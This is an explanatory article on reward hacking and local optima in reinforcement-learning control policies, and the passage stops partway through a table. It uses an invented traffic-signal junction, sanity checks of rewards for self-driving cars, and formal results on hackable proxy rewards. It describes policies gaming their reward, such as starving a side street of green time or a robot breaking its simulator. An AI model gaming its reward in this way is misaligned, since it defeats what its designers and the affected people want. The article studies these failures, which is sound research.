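# Reward hacking and local optima in control policies trained on a numerical reward

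## How a control policy is learned from a number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and a training procedure changes the program so that actions followed by high scores become more frequent. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. A control policy is one whose actions control equipment or a physical process, such as a robot arm, a battery storage system or a set of traffic lights.

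Such training can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse, because users see a controller that does its job badly in both cases. The policy may score highly while defeating the purpose of the task, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. Or training may get stuck at a local optimum, where the policy's behaviour is mediocre and stops improving even though some quite different behaviour would score higher on the same reward.

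OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online tutorial, lists uses of the method in simulated and physical robots, Go, Dota, and Atari games played from raw pixels. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds autonomous driving, communication networks, traffic control and data-centre cooling. From 2022 onward, the method also became central to language models. Developers first used it to make models' answers better match human preferences, and later to train models on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as solving mathematical problems, writing code that passes its tests, and completing errands as an agent.

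### State, action, reward, return

A hypothetical road junction illustrates the basic terms. A main road carries 900 vehicles an hour, a side street carries 100, and a signal controller sets which of them has the green light. Every five seconds, it either keeps the lights as they are or changes them.

The state is the situation at a given moment, in as much detail as matters for what happens next. Here it consists of the queue on each road, which light is green, and how long it has been green. The action is the choice to keep the current light or change it. The policy turns a state into an action, or into probabilities ("in this state, change with probability 0.3"). In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training alters the numbers inside it, called parameters. The environment is everything outside the controller. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and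 the learner receives a reward, which is a single number, and the cycle repeats.

The standard mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In practice, if the sensors do not register how long the first car on the side street has waited, a policy that uses only the current readings cannot take the wait into account. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they minimise costs where machine-learning researchers maximise rewards.

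The learner's target is the return, the sum of rewards over time, and not the next reward. Bista's example is a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd earns the most at this moment, but the battery is low, and a detour to the charging station earns more over the whole mission. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

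Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and determines how far into the future rewards affect training. *0. RL Basics*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives a rule of thumb that the effective horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or a little over eight minutes at the junction. With γ = 0.9 it is ten steps, or fifty seconds, which may be less than one full cycle of the lights. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight with γ = 0.99 and almost none with γ = 0.9. A steady reward r adds up to r/(1−γ), so a controller that receives 26.4 at every step with γ = 0.99 has a return of 2,640.

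Arrivals are random, and the policy's choices often are too. The goal of training is therefore to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways a run could go. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

### How training raises the return

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the procedure that OpenAI's *Part 3* lays out, the learner runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records every state, action and reward. For each action it adds up the rewards that came afterwards and ignores the earlier ones, which the action cannot have caused. From that total it subtracts a baseline, most commonly an estimate of the average return from that state, so that the remainder measures whether the action turned out better or worse than usual. It then shifts the parameters so that better-than-usual actions become more probable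 and worse-than-usual actions less so, and collects a fresh batch with the slightly changed policy. In symbols, each update moves the parameters along the average of

∇ log π(a | s) × (return after the action − baseline)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

Suppose cars are waiting on the side street at the junction, and the untrained controller is equally likely to keep the main road's green or to end it. From this state, runs return 2,655 on average when it keeps the green and 2,625 when it ends it, so the baseline, which is the average over all runs, is 2,640. The differences from the baseline are +15 and −15, so the next policy keeps the green a little more often, but the calculation doesn't include why keeping it gave a higher return.

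Value-based methods take a less direct route. They estimate, for each state and action, the return to expect if the controller takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The usual symbol is Q(s, a). Given good estimates, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest Q. The estimates come from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

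Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Each observed step provides a correction to an estimate. Suppose the estimate for keeping the green is 2,640, the step brings a reward of 27, and the best estimate in the next state is 2,650. The right-hand side is then 27 + 0.99 × 2,650 = 2,650.5. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, moves the old estimate part of the way towards that figure.

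Both families have to try actions that currently look inferior to find out whether those actions really are worse. A simple method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time and the best-known action otherwise. Bista warns that the learner can get stuck with poor behaviour if it explores too little, and that too much exploration wastes time or causes harm.

OpenAI's *Part 2* describes policy optimisation as more stable than Q-learning, because "you directly optimize for the thing you want", and Q-learning as more data-efficient when it works, because it can reuse old experience. "The thing you want" here is the expected return, and neither family of methods checks whether that return matches what the designers want. The measures that practitioners watch during training don't check this either. OpenAI cautions that in policy-gradient training the loss (the quantity that the software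 minimises at each update) does not indicate performance, and that only the average return is worth following. A rising average return is therefore the normal sign of success, but it measures only the reward that the designers chose.

Trial and error also takes many trials, some of which go badly. Bista points out that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, and an operator cannot deliberately overload a live network, so training happens mostly in simulators. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), an agent learns by setting green times at a simulated junction. The trained policy then uses only the current traffic and signal state, without a forecast of demand. OpenAI notes that when an agent learns its model of the environment from experience, training can exploit errors in that model, producing a policy that does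 well inside the model but badly, sometimes terribly, outside it.

### Proxy reward and true objective

Somebody has to choose the number that training uses as its reward. This proxy reward stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. Even when the two are close, training optimizes the policy only for the proxy.

The designer of a reward function has to make many choices. The 2026 signal-control design adds weighted terms for throughput, queues and waiting time, with a weight of 0.3 on waiting. A scaling constant keeps the waiting term to a suitable size, and the total is limited to between −100 and 100. Changing the weights can change which policy is optimal. Bista writes that the drone wastes energy if the reward puts too much weight on service, and serves people poorly if it puts too much on energy. He warns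 that a badly designed reward can yield behaviour that is "mathematically optimal but practically wrong".

The choice of quantities in the reward formula matters as much as their weights. *DeCoR* (2026), a system that jointly designs pedestrian crossings and their signal timing, includes a test on a real urban corridor with 202 vehicles and 2,223 pedestrians an hour. Mean vehicle speed would be an easy reward to compute there, but it would leave out the pedestrians, who make up about eleven in every twelve road users.

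At the invented junction, the proxy reward is the mean speed of all vehicles. A traffic department might well choose it, because detectors supply the figures and signal controllers are generally meant to make traffic faster. The true objective is harder to state. The city wants traffic to move without sacrificing anybody, and the speed on the slower street crudely represents this. The four policies below are also invented, and speeds are in kilometres an hour.

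| Policy | Main road | Side street | Proxy reward (mean over all vehicles) | True objective (slower street) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the start | 28 | 12 | 26.4 | 12 |
| B, tolerable | 38 | 20 | 36.2 | 20 |
| C, what the city wants | 42 | 32 | 41.0 | 32 |
| D, side street never released | 50 | 0 | 45.0 | 0 |

The proxy for policy A is (900 × 28 + 100 × 12) / 1,000 = 26.4, and the other rows use the same calculation. Because the speeds are steady averages, the return is proportional to the proxy column, so the policies rank in the same order on both.

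From A to B to C, both columns rise together, so a team that had seen only these three policies would have no reason to distrust the proxy. Policy D breaks the agreement. Moving from C to D adds 8 km/h on the main road, which raises the mean by 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and removes 32 km/h on the side street, which lowers it by 0.1 × 32 = 3.2, so the proxy gains 4.0. In general, a change raises this proxy whenever the side street loses less than nine km/h for each km/h gained on the main road. D scores highest of the four by the formula without any malfunction, but after an hour of it about a hundred cars are waiting at a light that has not changed.

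Engineers who work on real signals worry about milder versions of D. *DeCoR* bases its reward on the longest individual wait multiplied by the total queue, to prevent a policy that improves average flow while imposing extreme delays on a few. For safety and regulatory reasons, the 2026 signal-control design does not let the learner choose the order of the signal phases, only the green times. Such a controller can give a side street a short green but cannot drop it from the cycle.

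Suppose a learner reaches B instead of D, and every small adjustment there, such as a second more or less of green, lowers the mean speed. Training then stops at a score of 36.2, although 41.0 and 45.0 are possible. The learner has failed by the standard of its own reward, and anyone who knows that higher scores are possible can detect the shortfall from the score alone. Drivers are still better off than they were under A, because traffic on both streets moves faster.

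At D the learner has met the training objective with the highest score in the table, so more training would not correct its behavior, and the curve of average return shows no problem. Finding the failure requires looking at the side street or taking a second measurement that the reward leaves out.

A learner at B needs a better search, through more exploration, a different starting point or perhaps some guidance, while a learner at D needs a different reward or a rule against holding one street at red. Improving the search alone can make things worse. If the reward is still mean speed, a learner at B may stop at C, but it may equally go on to D, which scores higher. Changing the reward alone may not be enough either. If the reward were the speed on the slower street, D would score zero and C would score highest, but a learner at B might still find no small change that improves its score.

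## What a numerical reward leaves out

Nobody who set up the junction's mean-speed reward would have wanted the side street to stay at red for an hour. Drivers and engineers take it for granted that everybody gets a turn, and traffic law is based on the same assumption, so it is easy to forget to put this in the formula. Such shared understandings are part of a system's socio-technical context, which is the people, norms, laws, institutions and equipment around it that give its task a meaning. Researchers in science and technology studies, which examines technology together with the society that uses it, call a system socio-technical if it has both technical and social parts. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains that a technology needs both people and machines to work as intended.

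A common explanation for badly behaved controllers is that training strips this context away. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The learner receives nothing about the purpose of its task except the number.
2. What the designers want depends on norms, laws, roles and affected people, which a human worker takes into account unasked.
3. Whatever the number omits has no weight in training.
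4. Strong optimisation therefore trades the omitted things away for more of the rewarded ones.

If all four conditions hold, the policy will score well but serve people badly, which is reward hacking. The argument does not explain local optima, because none of the conditions concerns a learner that stops improving. People sometimes blame missing context for both failures, however.

A policy can learn a good deal about people from its observations, for instance that pedestrians step into the road near schools, but this only helps it predict what will happen. The reward alone determines which outcomes training favours. An outcome that the reward omits can still matter indirectly if it affects something the reward counts. For example, if the reward is the mean speed on a main road, training would discourage a side-street queue that spilled back and blocked that road, because the queue would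 lower the mean speed.

### Contracts with gaps

The comparison with a human worker comes from the economics of contracts. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. A complete contingent contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that economists and lawyers have long considered such contracts impossible in practice. People cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver a quantity of peas next Tuesday for a fixed price, does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

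Reward designers face the same obstacles, which is why Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the point to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input-output pair.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract pays only for boxes walks around the vase, because courts and customs add implied terms to the contract, and the mover may have to pay for the breakage, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. The implied terms also vary with the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients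 urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, and that the machine would have to learn to predict what the community would condemn.

Human workers also neglect what their pay omits when the incentive is strong enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic study of repair shops that pay mechanics per completed repair, which leads mechanics to mislead customers about what their cars need. Another study explains why a fixed salary for teachers may be better than pay based on test scores, which draws effort away from goals that are hard to measure, such as creative problem-solving. But a dishonest mechanic still has something to lose outside the pay formula, such as customers or a clear conscience,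 whereas a policy in training does not.

Selbst and colleagues warn of a "formalism trap" in machine learning that aims at fair decisions, for example in hiring or bail. The trap is to expect a mathematical definition to capture everything that fairness means. Fairness depends partly on procedure. Firing somebody because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason can be legal, and a reward that depends only on outcomes would be the same in both cases. Fairness also depends on the setting. A false positive in a résumé screen gives the employer a little extra work, but in a criminal court it can keep a person locked up. People also dispute what fairness requires, and courts, legislatures and campaigns keep changing the answer, so fixing a definition in code means taking a side. Selbst and colleagues discuss prediction rather than control, but the same questions arise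 when a traffic signal controller divides waiting time between a rich district and a poor one.

### Why omitted things tend to get worse

A policy may ignore something its reward omits without destroying it, so the claim that omitted things get traded away needs its own argument. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives one in the form of a theorem. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them, but limited resources prevent her from having more of everything. The machine's proxy reward depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

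The model's example is a system that recommends content. The person cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and her utility is the sum of the four scores. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the scores to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting values and no score allowed below zero.

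| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the incomplete proxy at first raises the person's utility from 16 to 20, but further optimisation lowers it. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy reward and reduces her utility by almost 2, leaving her worse off than before the system started.

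Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges to a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were above that value, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final.

A further theorem concerns how far utility can fall. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy brings the person down to that level or below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the kind described if and only if, for each level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The theorem also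 assumes that utility, the resource constraint and the proxy are continuous and strictly increasing in their attributes, that the machine eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go, and that nobody changes the proxy along the way.

The theorem's assumptions show when an incomplete reward is a concern. The rewarded and omitted things must compete for a resource, as the two roads at the junction compete for green time. A robot with an equally short path on either side of the vase gains nothing by breaking it, though its reward doesn't discourage breaking it either. The optimiser must also be strong enough to get past the balanced stage, and a weak learner that stopped there would leave the person better off. The floor matters too, because it keeps the damage in the table moderate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the machine holds the unmentioned attributes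 constant, and that a person who keeps revising the proxy can gain steadily, provided that the machine changes the world slowly and wastes no resources. The theorem therefore applies to an incomplete reward that people write once and never revise.

### Whether one number could be enough

People who say that a number omits the social context may mean that no single number could express what people want, in which case designers would have to give up on single-number (scalar) rewards. Or they may mean only that nobody has written down the right number, which designers would then have to find.

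The case for a single number starts from the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. "Reward is Enough" (Silver and colleagues, 2021) went further, proposing that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". A reply, "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021), quotes their claim that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

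If this view is right, designers don't need to write any norms into the reward, because a learner will pick up social understanding wherever that increases its reward. A delivery robot rewarded for its firm's long-run profit would learn to avoid vases, because customers who lose a vase go elsewhere. This is a good reply to the claim that a learner cannot acquire what a human worker knows, but it depends on the reward reflecting the consequences of the robot's actions. A passer-by who isn't a customer has little effect on a delivery firm's profits.

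Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. A reward and a discount factor that rank all of these as the goal does exist if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent.
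- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when both come with the same chance of C.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step.

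The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they already yield a number u for each whole history. The fifth splits that number into rewards that depend only on the latest step:

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history)

These conditions are mild for many engineering tasks, but social goals can violate them. Bowling and colleagues say a person may be unable to compare virtues such as justice and mercy, which violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparability or incommensurability. Someone who believes that no saving of travel time could justify any added risk of a death violates continuity. Governments do make that trade, however. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the US Department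 of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure used to price small reductions in the risk of death.

A harder problem for public systems is that the theorem starts from one set of preferences, and a city's residents have many. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the finding from welfare economics that individuals' assessments of their own welfare are not enough to build a coherent ranking for society. That also requires collective judgements about what to value, which somebody must make before the theorem applies.

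Even when the goal is clear, a reward may be unable to express it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks and environments, no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step, can express the task. Suppose a car crosses two stretches of road and should keep to the same side on both, whether left or right. The state records only which stretch the car is on. Let left and right earn a and b on the first stretch, and c and d on the second. The two good policies earn a + c and b + d, and the two bad ones earn a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the good policies cannot both score higher than the bad ones, whatever the four numbers are.

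Recording the side on which the car drove before as part of the state solves the problem, because the reward can then favour staying on that side. The problem in this example came from the designers' choice of state, not from the use of one number. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a task and construct it if so. Another solution is to use several reward numbers side by side. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies (policies that always choose the same action in the same state) can be characterised by a reward of this form.

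*Scalar reward is not enough* disputes Silver and colleagues' view that methods with several objectives are solutions for special cases. Knox and colleagues point out that keeping the objectives separate lets operators change the weights after training, for example when fuel prices change. But somebody still has to choose weights before a car can drive, so separate objectives only postpone the decision about what matters more.

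### Checking the rewards of self-driving cars

Driving is a useful case for testing which complaint matters more in practice, because its goals are familiar and researchers have published many rewards for it. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them in detail. They devised eight sanity checks. Five examine the reward function itself, and the other three examine how trained policies behave, how the designers arrived at the reward, and how fully a publication describes the task. Failing one of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

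| Check | What it looks for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, without a guarantee that it does no harm | 13 of 19 publications added such rewards, and none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | A higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 reward functions |
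| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | Nothing catastrophic, but one racing car always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that people value and the reward lacks | Passenger comfort, for example |
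| Redundant attribute | Two terms that count the same outcome | Collisions and repair costs, for example |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward that designers adjusted until the learner behaved well | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Unreported rewards, discount factors, time steps or ending conditions | 9 of 10 publications |

The reward for CARLA, a driving simulator published in 2017, illustrates the preference check. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained. It deducts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues assume ranges from 0 to 1, and up to 2 points each for overlapping the sidewalk or the other lane. They compare three outcomes for a one-kilometre trip. A car that succeeds earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. A car that swerves out of its lane and crashes halfway, with total damage, earns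 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. A car that stays parked earns 0. A certain crash therefore scores far higher than staying parked. For staying parked to score higher, the weight on damage would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times its actual value.

Two of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison ranked the parked car above the crash, and the risk check exposed them too. One of the two, for crossing intersections with an obstructed view, deducts 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for arriving. Knox and colleagues estimate −10.1 for a crash halfway, −1 for waiting out the time limit and 0.8 for success. Driving and waiting score equally when the probability p of success satisfies

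−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Each crossing is only some 20 metres long, so the reward favours driving over waiting even when the car crashes once every 110 metres.

These figures describe how much crashing a reward allows, and a policy trained on it may crash less often. In both examples a successful trip scores highest, so a policy that can drive safely scores highest by doing so. The estimates also leave out discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash came from a racing video game.

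The designers of these rewards knew that crashes are bad, and most of the formulas include a penalty for them, but the penalty was far too small. This supports the complaint that nobody wrote the right number. The error was a basic one that a few lines of arithmetic would have revealed.

Other gaps are social. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the share of the route completed. Under this reward, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway earns the same on average as one that cancels half of its trips and completes the rest, although passengers would much prefer the second service. How bad it is to stop halfway also depends on the purpose of the trip, such as whether the passenger is going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack. Penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, lost time and even imprisonment, which have no obvious common unit. *A Review of Reward Functions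 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the right reward also changes with region, weather and type of road.

Missing context may account for a good deal of reward hacking, but in the driving study's example, adding context makes a local optimum more likely. Designers might defend a small crash penalty by arguing that a beginner crashes often, so a realistic penalty would teach it that the best policy is never to move. The learner would then be stuck at a local optimum because the reward reflected how seriously society regards crashes. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both remedies change how the learner searches but not the final reward.

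### Controllers that change the people around them

A reward that fits the context at first may stop fitting it later, because people respond to the controller. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of feedback, including control feedback and behavioural feedback. In control feedback, the action depends on the latest measurement, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace because the room is cold. In behavioural feedback, the controller learns from the results of earlier actions, as when a smart thermostat studies past temperatures and heats more aggressively in winter. The data it learns from depend partly on what its earlier versions did.

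Exogenous feedback comes from outside the environment that the designers specified. People in the house may change their clothes and habits because of the new temperatures, and other appliances may use more electricity. Both effects can alter the temperature that the thermostat measures. Lambert and colleagues also describe a news recommender trained to maximise clicks. Its designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors notice which headlines get recommended and start writing clickbait. The reward does not include the harm done by worse headlines, and designers can hardly predict such effects. Lambert and colleagues therefore propose that designers keep a running record, called a Reward Report, of how the system and its surroundings change.

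Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, make a related point with a hypothetical video app. Total watch time is a natural reward, and a learner can raise it without any theory of how videos affect viewers. The resulting policy may be optimal for the task as specified and still miss what people use the app for. Designers decide whether users' behaviour is part of the state and which of its consequences count, and in doing so they make choices on users' behalf. Gilbert and colleagues write that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy".

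Feedback of this kind can also make a bad policy look better. If the junction's side street never got a green light, its drivers would soon find other routes. Once no cars waited there, the mean speed would rise from 45 to 50 km/h, and the reward would not account for the detours.

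## What counts as reward hacking

Moving from policy C to policy D at the junction raises the mean speed and brings the side street to a halt. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built the first formal definition of reward hacking on comparisons of this kind. Their definition involves an environment, a set of policies that a learner might produce, a proxy reward, and a true objective, which they also treat as a reward function. The proxy is hackable relative to the true objective if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

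J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count, so a proxy may treat two policies as equal even though people care about the difference.

With a discount factor of 0.99, going from C to D raises the proxy return from 4,100 to 4,500 and lowers the true return from 3,200 to 0, so mean speed is hackable relative to the speed on the slower street. A fixed order of signal phases would remove D from the set. The same two rewards would then be unhackable, because their returns rise together across A, B and C.

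The definition does not depend on whether a learner ever moves from C to D. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left out the course of training because nobody can predict it well. As an example, they cite a simulated running robot that, with better optimisation, learned a cartwheeling gait that outscored earlier gaits by so much that it broke the simulator.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each. This proxy is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms, because no choice scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the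 owner values them at 1 and 2. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

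The proxy in this example is no longer safe if the robot can randomise. Suppose the robot cleans each room with some probability that training can adjust. Raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 adds 0.1 to the proxy but reduces the value to the owner by 0.1 on average.

Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same return. They prove that, over the set of all policies, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is unhackable only if the two rank all policies in the same order. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends on the current step, but nothing about how the environment behaves.

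The proof rests on a geometric picture. For each policy, count how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits just as the return discounts later rewards. The expected return is then a plain weighted sum:

J(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) × count(s, a)

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its counts, and each reward is a direction in which the return grows. Policies with equal returns lie on a flat sheet perpendicular to that direction. If a policy has other policies on every side of it, and the proxy and the true objective point in different directions, their sheets through that point cross. Between the sheets is a wedge of policies with a higher proxy return and a lower true return. If both rewards point the same way, there is no such wedge, and they rank all policies the same.

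The argument requires only one small region of policies with neighbours on every side. Skalse and colleagues show that such regions exist among policies that are near-optimal on the proxy and among almost deterministic policies. The argument therefore still applies if we ignore bad policies or very random ones.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true objective has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent. This covers the set of all deterministic policies when states and actions are finite. To find such a proxy, they gradually change the true objective into its negative, which reverses every ranking, and stop when two policies that used to differ first become tied. The reward at that point has not reversed any ranking, but it no longer distinguishes everything the true objective does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*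 (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' counts must not all lie on a single line. The counts of two policies always do, so any non-trivial proxy for just two policies either agrees with the true objective or reverses it.

Designers cannot rely much on the finite case because policy-gradient methods adjust probabilities continuously. It also guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, not that designers have found it.

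None of this depends on society or norms. Missing context can make a proxy rank policies differently from the true objective, but so can a reward that leaves out the kitchen. Unlike the result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the theorem does not require competition for resources, but its conclusion is weaker. It establishes that a harmful switch between policies exists, whether or not training finds it. Skalse and colleagues do draw a lesson about context. If the true objective is everything people value, a reward for a narrow task, such as carrying boxes, is bound to be hackable.

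### How bad a hack is

Nearly every proxy is hackable by this definition, so hackability cannot separate dangerous proxies from acceptable ones. Suppose that moving half a second of green time to the main road raises the mean speed from 41.0 to 41.1 km/h and lowers the side street's speed from 32.0 to 31.8. The policies before and after this change make the proxy hackable, just as C and D do. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that one cannot tell from a proxy's hackability whether training will produce a beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic policy.

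They propose a scale with two fixed points. The baseline value is the true return if nobody deploys the system at all. The orthogonal value is the true return of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build with blocks, it would be the value of a random jumble of blocks where players had built a city. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

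V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In one toy example from Marklund and colleagues, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system that achieves 7.0 has undone about a tenth of what people had, and one that achieves 3.9 has undone half. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but Marklund and colleagues hardly consider that a catastrophe. If the city's old signals gave the side street 25 km/h, the half-second change would leave everybody better off than before, and D would be harmful but far less bad than the loss of a city. The scale requires judging what a world unrelated to human wishes is worth, and the argument that such a world would be catastrophic in Minecraft is informal.

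Skalse and colleagues concede much of this, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and writing that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition is strict partly because it is symmetric, so it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true objective, which training is unlikely to find. They suggest two softer versions, one that ignores small losses of true return and another that weights each pair of policies by how likely training is to reach it.

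*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a graded version for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the learner's model of the environment is wrong. A pair of policies counts only if both differences in return exceed a tolerance ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, a simple bound allows reversals of up to about 100 times the model's error when γ = 0.9, and 10,000 times when γ = 0.99. Similar reasoning applies when the reward is wrong. If the proxy is never more than d away from the true reward at any step, no reversal can exceed d/(1 − γ) on both measures. At the junction, d is at least 45, the gap under policy D, so this bound is too loose to help, though it would be useful for a proxy that was almost right everywhere.

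Another reply is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two, the best policy for the proxy and a trusted reference policy. If the trusted policy is B and training produces D, the learner has hacked the reward, because the proxy rises from 36.2 to 45.0 while the slower street falls from 20 to 0. Producing C would not count as hacking. A definition based on proxies that correlate with the true objective also uses a reference policy. Marklund and colleagues point out that doing worse than a very good reference need not be harmful, and that a single reference point gives no scale. Still, the two-policy test matches ordinary usage better than hackability does, because it concerns the policy that training produced.

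### Where the fault lies

Calling a proxy reward hackable does not identify what is wrong with it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort faulty proxies into three kinds, which they illustrate with traffic examples.

| Kind | Difference from the true objective | Traffic example | Case from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The same concerns, with the wrong relative importance | Commute time and acceleration both count, but acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, counts too little | The tiny crash penalty in CARLA |
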